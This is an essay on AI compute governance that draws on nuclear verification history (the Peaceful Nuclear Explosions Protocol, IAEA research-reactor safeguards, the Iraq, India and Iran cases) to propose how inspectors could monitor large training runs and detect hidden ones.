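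A treaty on training could define a group of runs in a similar way. Runs might belong together if they overlap in time or start within 30 days of each other, and if they share a machine, a dataset or some of their code. Ordinary software libraries shouldn't count as shared code, or many unrelated runs would be grouped together. As with the explosions, each run would need only one such link to another run in the group. If the group's total exceeded a set limit, observers would have the right to measure every run in it.

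### Notice and observers

The treaty's Protocol, which has the same legal force as the treaty, requires more information as the planned yield rises. The host must announce every explosion at least 90 days before workers begin putting the devices into the ground, or 180 days if the total yield exceeds 100 kilotons. The announcement must give the purpose, place, date, total yield and type of rock. Above 50 kilotons, the host must also give the yield, position and depth of each device. Above 75 kilotons, it must add a description of the local geology, and above 100 kilotons, it must add a map and a list of the project's buildings.

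The host announces the planned time of each detonation, to the second, at least two days ahead. It reports the actual time and yield within 90 days of the detonation, and for a year the other side may ask it to clarify any information it has provided. In an emergency the host may give as little as 30 days' notice, but only for a total yield of up to 100 kilotons. If it changes its plans in a way that requires more checking, it must normally wait another 90 days.

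Observers have a right to attend if the planned total yield exceeds 150 kilotons, which in practice means a group of explosions. Between 100 and 150 kilotons, they may attend only if both governments, after consulting, consider it appropriate, so the host can keep them away by disagreeing. At 100 kilotons or less, the Protocol does not provide for observers.

For the largest explosions, observers may arrive 20 days before the first device goes into the ground. They check that the surroundings match the stated purpose, so a supposed canal should have a route, surveys and construction equipment. They examine rock samples, watch workers lower each device into its hole, and have a clear view of the entrance until everyone leaves the area. The number of observers depends on the number of devices, and up to 20 could be present for the explosion of a group of ten devices totalling the full 1,500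 kilotons.

The host keeps "sole and exclusive control" of the explosion throughout. Observers can record a violation, and their government can complain to a joint commission, but they can't refuse permission. Under the AI draft, inspectors can block a medium-sized run. I think the nuclear arrangement is better for scientific work, because a foreign government can insist on watching but can't block a cancer model for some unrelated reason.

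### Measuring the shock wave

To measure yield, observers use a cable in the same hole as the device. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the near end towards the surface. SLIFER, one instrument available in 1976, used the cable's resonant frequency to measure how much of it was still intact. The record showed where the shock wave was at each moment, and therefore how fast it was moving. The shock wave from a larger explosion stays fast for longer.

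The distance at which the shock wave slows to a given speed grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the yield increases the distance by only about 26 percent. An error of 10 percent in the distance causes an error of around 30 percent in the yield estimate, so the Protocol sets strict rules for the holes. For a 150-kiloton device, the end of the cable must be about 16 metres from the canister that holds the device. Close to the device, workers must fill the hole with material at least 70 percent as dense as the surrounding rock, because an empty space would change how the shock wave travels.

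One explosion in a group must not disturb the measurement of another. Two 150-kiloton devices in separate holes 200 metres apart, for example, must explode within about 25 milliseconds of each other, before the shock wave from one can reach the other's cable. If a group's total yield is above 500 kilotons, observers may also set up a temporary network of seismic stations nearby.

This work produces a good estimate of one number for each explosion, its yield, which is enough to determine whether the explosion stayed within the 150-kiloton limit. The observers don't need to know how the device works.

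### Instruments and secrets

The host feared that foreign instruments beside a nuclear device might record something about its design, and the observers feared that the host might tamper with the instruments. Under the 1976 Protocol, observers may use either the host's equipment or their own. If they choose their own, they first lend the host a sample set to study. Later they deliver two identical sets in sealed containers, and the host chooses which one they will use. The host may keep the other set until 30 days after the explosion and examine it without restriction.

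The observers can't safely hide a listening device in either set because they don't know which one the host will choose. The procedure also protects the observers, who can check their seals and keep the chosen set in their custody or in agreed storage once it reaches the site. Each set has two recorders that run at the same time. After the explosion both sides get copies of the data, and a draw decides which recorder the observers take home.

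Observers may not see into the canister, read documents about the device's design or approach the equipment that fires it. They may not try to learn these things "by physical, visual or technical means". The host may not leave secret documents out as an excuse to exclude observers. The host's staff take any photographs the observers want, using the observers' own instant camera, and each side gets a print. Observers need the host's consent before publishing any measurements.

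Much of this would work for computing. Observers of a large run could bring two identical monitoring boxes and let the institute choose one for use and have its engineers dismantle the other. The box would have no wireless link and would accept no software updates after delivery, since an update could make it collect information it shouldn't. Both sides would receive the same record. The method is weaker for chips than for cables, because a malicious circuit can be too small to find without destroying the chip and studying it under a microscope, but the institute could do this to the chips in the spare box.

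### Tighter rules in 1990

The treaties were not ratified for more than fourteen years. Both governments said they would respect the yield limits in the meantime, but the United States often struggled to tell whether the Soviet Union was doing so. In a 1976 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft told President Ford that estimates for two Soviet explosions that July would take several more weeks. It had sometimes taken sixty days just to receive the tapes from distant seismic stations.

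American officials came to think the original checks were too weak. Negotiators wrote a new Protocol between 1987 and 1990, and Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 1 June 1990. Both test treaties entered into force on 11 December that year. The new Protocol, which appears with the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), allows observers at explosions with much lower yields than the original did.

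| Planned yield | Observers in 1976 | Observers in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 kilotons | None | None |
| Above 35, up to 50 | None | Inspection by right |
| Above 50, up to 100 | None | Inspection or yield measurement by right |
| Above 100, up to 150 | Only if both sides agree | Inspection or yield measurement by right |
| Group above 150 | Yield measurement by right | Yield measurement and local seismic network by right |

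For explosions of 35 kilotons or less, the host no longer has to announce the purpose in advance, only the time. For larger explosions, it must give 180 days' notice, and every July it must say how many it plans for the following year. It also needs the other side's agreement to fire a device of more than 35 kilotons in a very large underground cavity, because the open space can muffle the seismic signal.

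Group explosions above 150 kilotons became harder to carry out. Under the 1976 Protocol, the host could go ahead if it followed the listed procedures. From 1990, it first had to agree on specific procedures with the other government and then wait at least 150 days. Either side could in effect block a group explosion by failing to agree, so the right to carry out large ones was mostly nominal.

The host's protections also grew. It may demand changes to any of the observers' instruments that threaten its security, and it may cut off and keep up to 150 metres of each type of cable to examine. If observers bring their own satellite telephone, the host can monitor everything they send over it. The observing government pays for nearly all of this, which discourages it from sending people just to be a nuisance. In an AI agreement with many parties, a common budget would be fairer, since otherwise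 only rich countries could afford to send observers.

### Rules that nobody used

Neither country has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since the treaty entered into force, according to NTI's *PNE Treaty*. The Soviet Union continued its programme until 1988, but the observer rules were not yet legally binding, and nothing suggests that American observers attended any of those explosions. Observers therefore seem never to have used their rights under the treaty at a peaceful explosion.

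The shock-wave method was tested in 1988, when each country used it to measure a weapon test at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with leading to ratification of the 1974 treaty. They are good evidence that rival experts can work beside a nuclear device and get a usable measurement. But both governments planned them as a show of cooperation and wanted them to succeed. They therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work with a host that wants to cheat, or on the harder job of measuring ten explosions a few milliseconds apart.

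The treaty's text is still evidence of what governments will sign. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven, and the test ban signed that year left out underground tests. In 1976 the Soviet Union accepted American observers on its soil, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said it had never before allowed under an arms control agreement. The most plausible reason is that this time it had to accept observers to get something it wanted. A state that hopes to use an exemption has a motive to let observers in that it lacks when inspectors come only to look for violations.

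It's harder to say whether the treaty's conditions were too heavy. The United States had lost interest in peaceful nuclear explosions before the treaty existed, and the Soviet programme ended for other reasons as well. If no laboratory ever applied for a large exempt training run under an AI agreement, the reason would be similarly unclear, because scientists might not have needed such runs or might have been put off by the paperwork. The agreement's staff should therefore record enquiries that never became applications.

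### A declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a genetics institute wants to train one DNA model with 10²⁵ FLOP, about five times as much as Evo 2. This would take a little over three weeks on a machine with 5,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues would have their technical body oversee such a run, but they do not say how. The Protocol could serve as a model for that oversight.

The institute would give at least 90 days' notice, stating the model's purpose, size and data, the planned FLOP, the machine and the dates. This should be manageable, because time on large public machines is often allocated a year ahead. Training rarely goes exactly to plan, however. Researchers may lower the learning rate when a model becomes unstable, or go back to an earlier copy after a fault. The Protocol's rule about changed plans would be a good test for such changes. The institute would have to stop and file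 a new declaration only if a change called for more checking. A new learning rate wouldn't, but adding a million research papers in English would.

Observers would have the right to attend any computing run above a fixed size. The 1976 treaty's middle size band, in which the host could refuse observers, is worth avoiding because a cheat would declare a run that fell inside it.

Observers could start measuring total computation by counting H100-hours. The declared run should take about 2.8 million, in which the chips could perform at most 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Network monitors would show whether all 5,000 chips were working on one model or in separate groups. These monitors would serve much the same purpose as the cable in the hole, because they would take measurements close to the work, which an electricity meter outside cannot do.

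Checking the program requires more. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that a developer save copies of the weights during training and let an inspector rerun parts of it. Suppose the institute divides its run into 10,000 equal segments and records a fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of each. After the run, observers choose 100 segments at random, rerun each from its starting weights with the declared code and data, and check whether the final weights match the recorded fingerprint. If 5 percent of the segments were false, the observers would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The reruns would take 10²³ FLOP, or less than five days on 256 H100s.

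This check has several weaknesses. Large machines don't always add numbers in the same order, so a rerun can give slightly different weights even when the institute hasn't cheated, and observers must allow some tolerance. Storing the copies takes a lot of space, about 1.6 million gigabytes for 10,000 full copies of a model with ten billion weights. The institute could also do the declared work faster than it admits and use the spare time for something else. If it hid a tenth of the machine's work this way, the hidden run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for a ban. Observers would have to time some segments on the real machine to find out how fast it can run.

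Training runs have one advantage over explosions here, which is that they can stop and resume from their last saved copy. If a cable fails at the moment of detonation, the measurement is lost, and the 1990 Protocol doesn't oblige the host to delay an explosion if the observers' equipment breaks down. An AI agreement could require a training run to pause whenever a monitor fails, which would lose perhaps an hour's work.

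### What observers would learn

The Protocol can let the whole interior of a nuclear device stay hidden because observers only have to measure its yield and look at its surroundings. At the site, they can judge whether somebody is really building a canal. But a machine hall looks the same whether the chips are training a DNA model or a chatbot. The code and data, which the institute may most want to protect, are also the best evidence of what it is doing. If a rule put them completely off limits, observers could measure a run reliably but couldn't confirm what kind of run it was.

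A computer inside the institute, sealed by both sides, might solve part of this. It would hold the code, data and saved weights. The observers would choose which segments to rerun and which samples of data to test, and the computer would report only whether each one passed. Both sides would have to trust the checking program, so they would need to write it together or at least read every line beforehand. Experts would still have to look at samples that failed or that no automatic test could classify.

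An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy, gives reasons to doubt that such arrangements would satisfy governments. The article considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size and accept monitoring of them. To confirm that a run stayed within its limit, monitors might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. If monitors ask for less, they will be less certain that the run stayed within its limit, and politicians at home can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

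The author thinks that AI makes this worse, because better analysis catches more cheating but also extracts more secrets from harmless-looking records. A list of chip failures, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal a laboratory's plans. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same records in ten years, with much better tools. The author calls for "filterability", which means that the inspected state should be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on. The author considers it still conjecture whether this is possible against a determined government.

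The history of the Protocol partly supports this argument. The two governments had hardly used their first set of rules before one of them wanted more assurance, and the threshold above which observers could attend by right fell from 150 kilotons to 35. Each extra right brought more foreign equipment closer to more devices. But the negotiators also gave the host new protections, and the matched sets, duplicate data and control over publication come close to what the author means by filterability. At least on paper, and for a single physical quantity, the host could grant more access without a proportional loss of secrets.

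The objection is also weaker for exempt science than for the frontier laboratories it was meant to cover. Operators of public supercomputers usually publish the number of chips, network design and measured speed, and many DNA databases are open to anyone. The institute also chooses whether to apply. If a government considers a machine too sensitive for foreign observers, it can run the model elsewhere or keep the run below the size at which observers come. This would be a loss for some scientists, particularly where the country's best machine also simulates nuclear weapons, but it may still be a fair condition for a run at ten times the ban's threshold.

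Protecting secrets would be a more serious problem if observed runs became routine. One record of chip failures reveals little, but monthly records over five years would show how a national machine ages and when its operators fall behind. The agreement should set a date for destroying detailed records, while keeping the total FLOP and the fingerprints of the weights. An inspector investigating an old violation might need the destroyed details, but I think that loss is acceptable because the totals and fingerprints are enough to count the FLOP used across a chain of models.

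### Repeating and relabelling

An explosion destroys its device and leaves a seismic record that the host can't erase. Another explosion would require another device and another hole, and if it were large, it would also be detectable from abroad. Observers who correctly measure a 120-kiloton explosion have therefore established nearly everything about it that is relevant to the treaty.

After a training run, the institute has software it can reuse and a model it can copy. Observers may correctly confirm that the institute trained only the DNA model and used 10²⁵ FLOP. The next day, someone could train the model further from its final weights, or run the same efficient software on another machine with text instead of DNA. Unlike a nuclear explosion, neither would produce a seismic signal. Any further training of the model should therefore require a new declaration, however little is added.

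The operator can also relabel a second run as, for example, a climate simulation. The nuclear treaties address relabeling by classifying explosions by location, and a computing agreement could similarly classify jobs by size and location. At a registered facility, any job that uses more than, say, 280,000 H100-hours, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP of training, would count as a training run unless the operator showed otherwise. The operator could easily do so for most climate models if it kept enough records to show that they produced no new weights.

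Such a rule catches only jobs that someone has recorded as large. An operator could still split a hidden run into short jobs or use an undeclared machine. Seismic stations gave both governments a fair chance of noticing a large unannounced explosion, but there is no comparable network to detect training runs. Even well-equipped observers at one declared run can't detect hidden ones, so an agreement also has to check what the machine does during the rest of the year.

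## Inspecting continuous work: research reactor safeguards

A research reactor resembles a shared supercomputer more closely than a single explosion does, because it runs for much of the year and serves many scientific groups. In 2018, IAEA safeguards covered around 150 facilities with research reactors. The reactors' designs vary widely, so inspectors adapt their methods to each type.

Research reactors split uranium atoms to produce neutrons, not electricity. Scientists aim beams of neutrons at materials to learn how their atoms are arranged, and place samples beside the core to make isotopes for hospitals. In a very common design, the core sits in a large pool of cooling water, where inspectors can usually see the fuel. Most research reactors produce 10 megawatts of heat or less, compared with about 3,000 for a large power station.

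### Two routes to bomb material

A state that wanted a bomb could take the reactor's fuel. Some research reactors use highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the metal is uranium-235. This fuel is only weakly radioactive before use, and a state could recover the uranium with ordinary chemical equipment. Used fuel is much harder to handle because of its radiation, but it still contains uranium-235 and some plutonium. Many reactors have switched to low-enriched fuel, from which a bomb would take much longer to make.

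A state could also use the reactor to make plutonium. If technicians place ordinary uranium in or near the core, some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can then separate. The fuel accounts would still balance, because the extra uranium was never recorded in them.

A supercomputer offers only the equivalent of the plutonium route. Its operators can run an undeclared job on declared chips without removing anything from the building. Reactor inspectors find this route harder to close. In *Safeguards at research reactors* (1996), Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, who both worked for the IAEA at the time, considered the agency's safeguards system reliable for declared material but said it needed strengthening against undeclared production.

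### Lawful from the start

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but allows research reactors, so these need no exemption. Article IV affirms every party's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. A government can therefore build a research reactor without proving that it needs one, provided it accepts inspections.

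Simulation would be lawful but monitored under the AI draft by Scher and colleagues, much as reactor operation is under safeguards. Reactor safeguards are therefore a good model for inspecting most of a scientific machine's work. They are a less complete model for exempt training, because the operator would have to justify that activity as well as open it to inspection.

The nuclear system is also unequal in a way that an AI agreement could hardly copy. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards voluntarily, and only at selected facilities. The IAEA has gained most of its experience in countries that had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under the AI draft, the largest machines to inspect would be in the United States and China, two of those five states.

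### What reactor inspectors do

Inspectors begin with the reactor's design. The state must tell the IAEA about a new reactor as soon as it decides to build one, and later supply the layout, the type and quantity of nuclear material, and the paths along which fuel will move. Inspectors use this information to work out where somebody could remove fuel or insert uranium, and therefore where to put cameras. They check the information again at least once a year.

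The operator keeps an account of every fuel element, and inspectors compare it with the state's reports. Seals on containers and cameras over the pool help show whether anyone has moved fuel between visits. Once a year, inspectors check the whole stock against the account, using instruments that measure the fuel's radiation without damaging it. If they can't reach the core, they may confirm that the reactor is sustaining a chain reaction, which requires a minimum amount of fuel.

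These methods overlap because each can be evaded in known ways. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists several, including putting dummy fuel elements in the racks and borrowing fuel from another site while inspectors are present. A computing centre could similarly borrow chips to fill gaps before a count, so inspectors would need to check serial numbers and, ideally, visit related sites on the same day.

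### Significant quantities and timeliness

Under the IAEA's model agreement, safeguards aim for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The agreement defines neither "timely" nor "significant". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a group of technical advisers proposed numbers for these terms in 1977.

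A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material a state might be able to make one bomb from, after allowing for losses during manufacture. In the 2022 glossary, it is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors combine this with the conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. When the IAEA estimates this time, it cautiously assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops and every other part of the weapon.

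| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

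The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the 2022 glossary. The targets come from the 2001 edition, as Cochran quotes it, and apply where the IAEA has not concluded that a country is free of undeclared nuclear work. They match the routine Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm described. At reactor sites holding more than one significant quantity, inspectors checked fresh highly enriched fuel every month and the fuel in the core and in storage every three months. The IAEA now writes a separate plan for each country, so actual intervals vary more.

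Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, considered the targets too slow. He calculated that in 1945 Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. A state could therefore finish its metal parts well before a monthly inspection. In his view, even detection within ten days would leave too little time for diplomacy. He also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. Inspections, he said, were too infrequent to meet even the existing targets, because of a shortage of resources and resistance from member states.

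His point about the monthly target is hard to rebut when a state has already prepared every other part of a bomb. Most states probably haven't, and doing so takes years and might attract attention. An AI developer has no comparable delay after training. The model can be copied and used as soon as its weights are final, so inspectors have to notice the training run while it is still going on.

### The 25-megawatt line

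Reactors above about 25 megawatts get extra checks because smaller ones can't make a significant quantity of plutonium in a year. As a rule of thumb, a reactor suited to making plutonium produces about one gram a day for each megawatt of heat. At 25 megawatts, that comes to about 9 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, or about 8 with normal interruptions.

For a larger reactor, the IAEA must check that nobody has secretly made 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year. Inspectors can analyse the design to see whether the reactor could make that much, or confirm that it has been shut down for too long to have done so. If it has been running, they can use cameras and seals to check that no extra uranium went in or came out, or compare the fuel it has consumed with the operator's account of how it ran. In 1996 about ten reactors under safeguards were large enough to need these checks.

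The equivalent threshold for computing would be 32 H100-equivalents, since a cluster of that size takes a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI draft is stricter, with monitoring above 16. But a threshold of one significant quantity a year means that reactors producing less get lighter checks, and several states have misused small reactors. Libya secretly irradiated several dozen small uranium targets in its 10-megawatt reactor between 1984 and 1990 and separated plutonium from at least two of them. The full extent of its programme became known only in 2003. PNNL, an American government laboratory, reported concerns that inspectors visited some reactors below 25 megawatts less than once a year, and that many cases of misuse were discovered long afterwards.

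A few grams of plutonium aren't enough for a bomb, but producing them teaches people how to make more, much as small training runs prepare a team for a large one. Inspectors who look only for complete forbidden runs will miss the smaller runs that teams use to prepare for them.

### Iraq: fuel in reach between two visits

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections of its two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In August 1990 it invaded Kuwait. Later that month its leaders ordered engineers to take the highly enriched fuel under safeguards and build a bomb within six months, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997). David Albright took part in the inspections after the war.

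The reactors had 175 highly enriched fuel elements, containing 39.5 kilograms of uranium. Albright gives an average enrichment of about 84 percent, so the fuel originally held around 33 kilograms of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. Yet Thome (1992), a former member of the IAEA's inspection team in Iraq, recorded that the agency's inspectors came only twice a year. The most likely explanation is that the inspectors counted each reactor's fuel separately. One reactor had about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 and the other about 22, so neither reached the 25 kilograms that would have led to more frequent inspections.

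Iraq planned to wait for the routine inspection of November 1990 and then take the fuel, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. By mid-January its engineers had installed chemical equipment in a shielded building and cut the ends off one fresh element. Allied bombing began on 17 January 1991 and destroyed the building before the engineers had extracted any uranium. Inspectors later accounted for all the fuel and removed it from the country. They learned of the plan only after General Hussein Kamel, who had given the order, defected in 1995.

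The engineers planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the easiest. Without the bombing, they would have dissolved all the fresh and lightly irradiated fuel by early May, about when the next routine inspection was due. That fuel originally contained about 22 kilograms of uranium-235. They would still have needed to finish the rest of the bomb, which several inspectors thought would have taken until mid-1991 at the earliest and perhaps until the end of the year.

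Monthly visits would have revealed the missing fuel after about thirty elements. They might not have stopped the work, because Iraq was already under an embargo and preparing for war. Safeguards deter a government that fears exposure, and by that winter Iraq had little left to lose from it. An AI agreement needs to address the same problem, since a government in a crisis could seize its own declared supercomputer knowing that it would soon be exposed.

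Iraq had also used a safeguards exemption to practice extracting plutonium. In 1988 its chemists processed a spent fuel element that the IAEA had exempted and recovered 2.26 grams. They later separated another 2.7 grams from uranium they had secretly irradiated in the reactor, which violated the safeguards agreement. The quantities were trivial, but the staff who later prepared to process the 175 elements had experience with this kind of laboratory work.

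### India: a promise without inspectors

Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, for peaceful purposes only, according to the summary in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). In return for a similar promise, the United States supplied heavy water, which helps such a reactor run on natural uranium. Albright estimates that a 40-megawatt reactor based on the same Canadian design could make 8 to 10 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

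Canada and India settled the checks on the fuel in a confidential letter of February 1960, which a Canadian diplomat showed to an American official. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) summarises it. India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although the letter acknowledged that nobody could separate it from the plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor. The American official told the diplomat he thought Canada had no safeguards.

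In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS fuel rods. India called the explosion peaceful, so by its own account it had kept its promise of peaceful use. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable by the American diplomat Schneider (1974), records that the United States had told India in 1970 that it did not accept this reading. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India now admits it was testing a weapon design. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take the reactor back, and CIRUS ran until 2010.

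IAEA safeguards never applied at CIRUS, so they did not fail there. The arrangement that did apply failed because India and its suppliers had not agreed on what "peaceful" meant, and because India did the checking. Canada did better with a later project, the Rajasthan power station, where it and India asked the IAEA in 1971 to administer safeguards.

An exporter of AI chips could make Canada's mistake by accepting a promise of "scientific use". Selling time on a machine in its own territory would be safer, because the exporter could see the jobs and cut off a customer who broke the terms. Letting inspectors examine only the jobs that an operator labels as exempt training would be the direct equivalent of the rule about Canadian fuel, because they could not tell what the rest of the machine was doing.

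Schneider's cable also quotes a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that a country could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. The operator of a computing centre could similarly report part of a hidden run as a series of failures, because jobs sometimes crash and researchers abandon runs that go wrong. Inspectors should ask for the last saved weights of any large job reported as failed.

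### How fast the checks must come

For computing, the timeliness rule requires the interval between checks to be shorter than the time a forbidden run takes. The times below are for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the AI draft's threshold for a ban, at the chip speed the draft assumes.

| H100-equivalents | Using the whole machine | Using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 256 | 46 days | 15 months |
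| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 24,000 (the size of JUPITER) | 12 hours | 5 days |

An unusually efficient team might need only half as long. Monthly visits would therefore come just too late even for a cluster of 256 chips, and an inspector would have to visit JUPITER several times a day.

The IAEA distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. The table's two columns apply the same distinction to computing. Seizing the whole machine gets the computation done quickly, but every other user would notice. A hidden job on a tenth of the machine takes ten times as long and disturbs few people. As with uranium, inspectors need to detect a seizure quickly and to keep careful long-term accounts that would reveal slow diversion.

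### Visits, meters and resident inspectors

Periodic visits are the cheapest method, but an operator who knows the dates can fit a short run between them. Surprise visits are better because the operator can't tell when it is safe to cheat. If inspectors came on 12 random days a year, they would have about a one-in-three chance of arriving during a 12-day run on 1,000 H100-equivalents. With 52 visits, the chance would be a little over 80 percent. For a half-day run on JUPITER, 52 visits would give a chance of only about 7 percent.

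An inspector who arrives during a prohibited computing job might still see nothing wrong, because the operator can pause the job and hide the saved weights while the inspector is at the gate. Reactor operators have more trouble hiding plutonium separation, because traces of plutonium escape into the surrounding area and inspectors can find them by wiping surfaces with a cloth, sometimes long after the work has stopped. Deleted files may also leave traces, but an operator can replace the disks.

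Continuous metering could detect a run whenever it took place. Meters could record how busy each chip is, how much electricity it draws and how much data it exchanges with other chips. *Mailbox approaches for research reactors safeguards* reviews a proposal to put hafnium wires in a reactor's core to monitor its power and the neutrons produced. The equivalent for computing would be a sealed counter, attached to each group of chips, that the operator could not reset or switch off unnoticed.

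Metering a supercomputer's total use would not detect AI training relabelled as scientific computing. A reactor at full power may be making medical isotopes, plutonium or both, with almost the same power reading. A supercomputer is also busy nearly all the time, so its total use reveals little about any one job. Traffic between the chips is more informative, because ordinary training produces a regular burst of data after each adjustment of the weights. But some simulations also exchange data at regular intervals, and a careful cheat could add false traffic. Meters also can't cover chips the operator never declared.

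Resident inspectors could investigate the cases that meters leave unclear. They could ask a researcher why a storm model needs the same data every hour, or notice that a group with no publications uses a fifth of the machine. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed American inspectors to live beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and check what came out of the gate. This worked because missiles are too big to hide among other cargo, but a trained model can be sent out over a network. Nor could a resident inspector read the code of the thousands of jobs that a large machine runs. Inspectors who stay for years may also come to trust the staff too much. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so 2,000 sites would need about 10,000 inspectors.

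A sensible division would put meters on every registered machine, use surprise visits to check the meters and records, and keep resident inspectors for the few machines that could finish a forbidden run in days. The "mailbox" in the reactor paper's title would link the meters to the visits. A reactor operator would file a declaration whenever fuel or irradiation targets moved, and inspectors would check the declarations on occasional random visits. For computing, the operator would file each large job's purpose, code fingerprint and starting weights before the job began. If entries couldn't be altered later, an operator who wanted to lie would have to do so before knowing whether inspectors would check.

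The largest machines would also need an automatic stop. Suppose an alarm goes off when an unregistered job has used 28,000 H100-hours, a tenth of what the forbidden run needs. On 1,000 chips this takes 28 hours, enough time for somebody to investigate. On JUPITER it takes 70 minutes, so the system would have to pause the job before anyone investigates. A wrongly paused simulation can resume from its last saved state with little harm. This partly answers Cochran's complaint that detection leaves no time for diplomacy, because the pause provides that time. An automatic stop would not work against a government that had seized the building and disabled the monitoring equipment, but other governments would at least notice the loss of signal within minutes.

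### No stock to weigh

If a camera fails at a reactor, inspectors can still count the fuel, and a new inventory can often repair the gap in the records. Computing leaves nothing comparable to count. If the meters stop for two days on a machine with 5,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors cannot learn what it ran during that time by counting its chips later. An agreement should therefore treat an unexplained gap in the meter records as seriously as missing fuel. When monitors fail, the agreement should require a pause of the whole machine, not only of the observed runs.

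Inspectors could at least use the records to account for chip time. They would multiply the number of chips by the hours in the month, subtract idle time and registered jobs, and ask about the remainder. Nuclear accountants do the same with material, and at plants that process it in bulk the totals never match exactly. Cochran estimated that a plant extracting plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year would have an unexplained difference of half to one significant quantity. Large supercomputers would have the same problem. JUPITER's chips provide about 210 million H100-hours a year, so an error of 1 percent could hide seven runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips can log their own hours far more exactly than chemists can measure dissolved plutonium, but the accounting still depends on the operator's description of each job.

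Inspectors can test that description by rerunning random samples, as they would for a declared training run. A real climate simulation leaves saved states, and inspectors could rerun the next simulated hour from any of them. If there are no saved states, or the rerun produces substantially different weather, the computing hours were probably used for something else.

For exempt training, the finished model is the best remaining evidence. Reactor inspectors compare the condition of used fuel with the operator's account of how the reactor ran. Similarly, a protein model's accuracy should roughly fit its declared size, data and computation. A much less accurate model than expected suggests that somebody used part of the declared computation for another job, while a much more accurate one may have had undeclared training. Skill and good data also affect accuracy, so a surprising result should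 lead to a closer check of the saved weights rather than straight to an accusation.

Inspectors cannot test a hidden model, so they would have to infer its existence from computing hours that no genuine output explains. They would also find nothing wrong if a laboratory honestly declared ten times as much training as its science required, because these checks establish only what a machine did, not whether the work was needed.

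## Testing the claimed need: Iran's 20 percent enrichment

The best-documented dispute over whether a state needed what it openly declared concerns a small research reactor in Tehran. Iran said it had to enrich uranium to nearly 20 percent to fuel the reactor and supply Iranian hospitals with medical isotopes. Other governments mostly accepted that the reactor needed fuel, but doubted that Iran had to produce it domestically or in such quantity. The UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, so Iran was in effect claiming an exemption based on need.

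### A reactor running short of fuel

The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor in 1967, along with 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, the reactor produces 5 megawatts of heat and could make at most 600 grams of plutonium a year, less than a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. In 1987 an Argentine institute converted it to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which still counts as low-enriched. Argentina then supplied 115.8 kilograms of this uranium, which arrived around 1993.

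By 2009 the reactor had only a year or two of fuel left, and Iran asked the IAEA to help it find a seller. The request was ordinary, since most countries with research reactors buy their fuel abroad. But Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent, and other governments saw a chance to reduce that stock.

### The failed swap

In October 2009 the United States, Russia, France and the IAEA proposed an exchange. Iran would ship Russia 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. About two-thirds of that weight was uranium. Russia would enrich the uranium to just under 20 percent, France would make it into fuel plates, and about a year later Iran would receive fuel containing roughly 120 kilograms of uranium.

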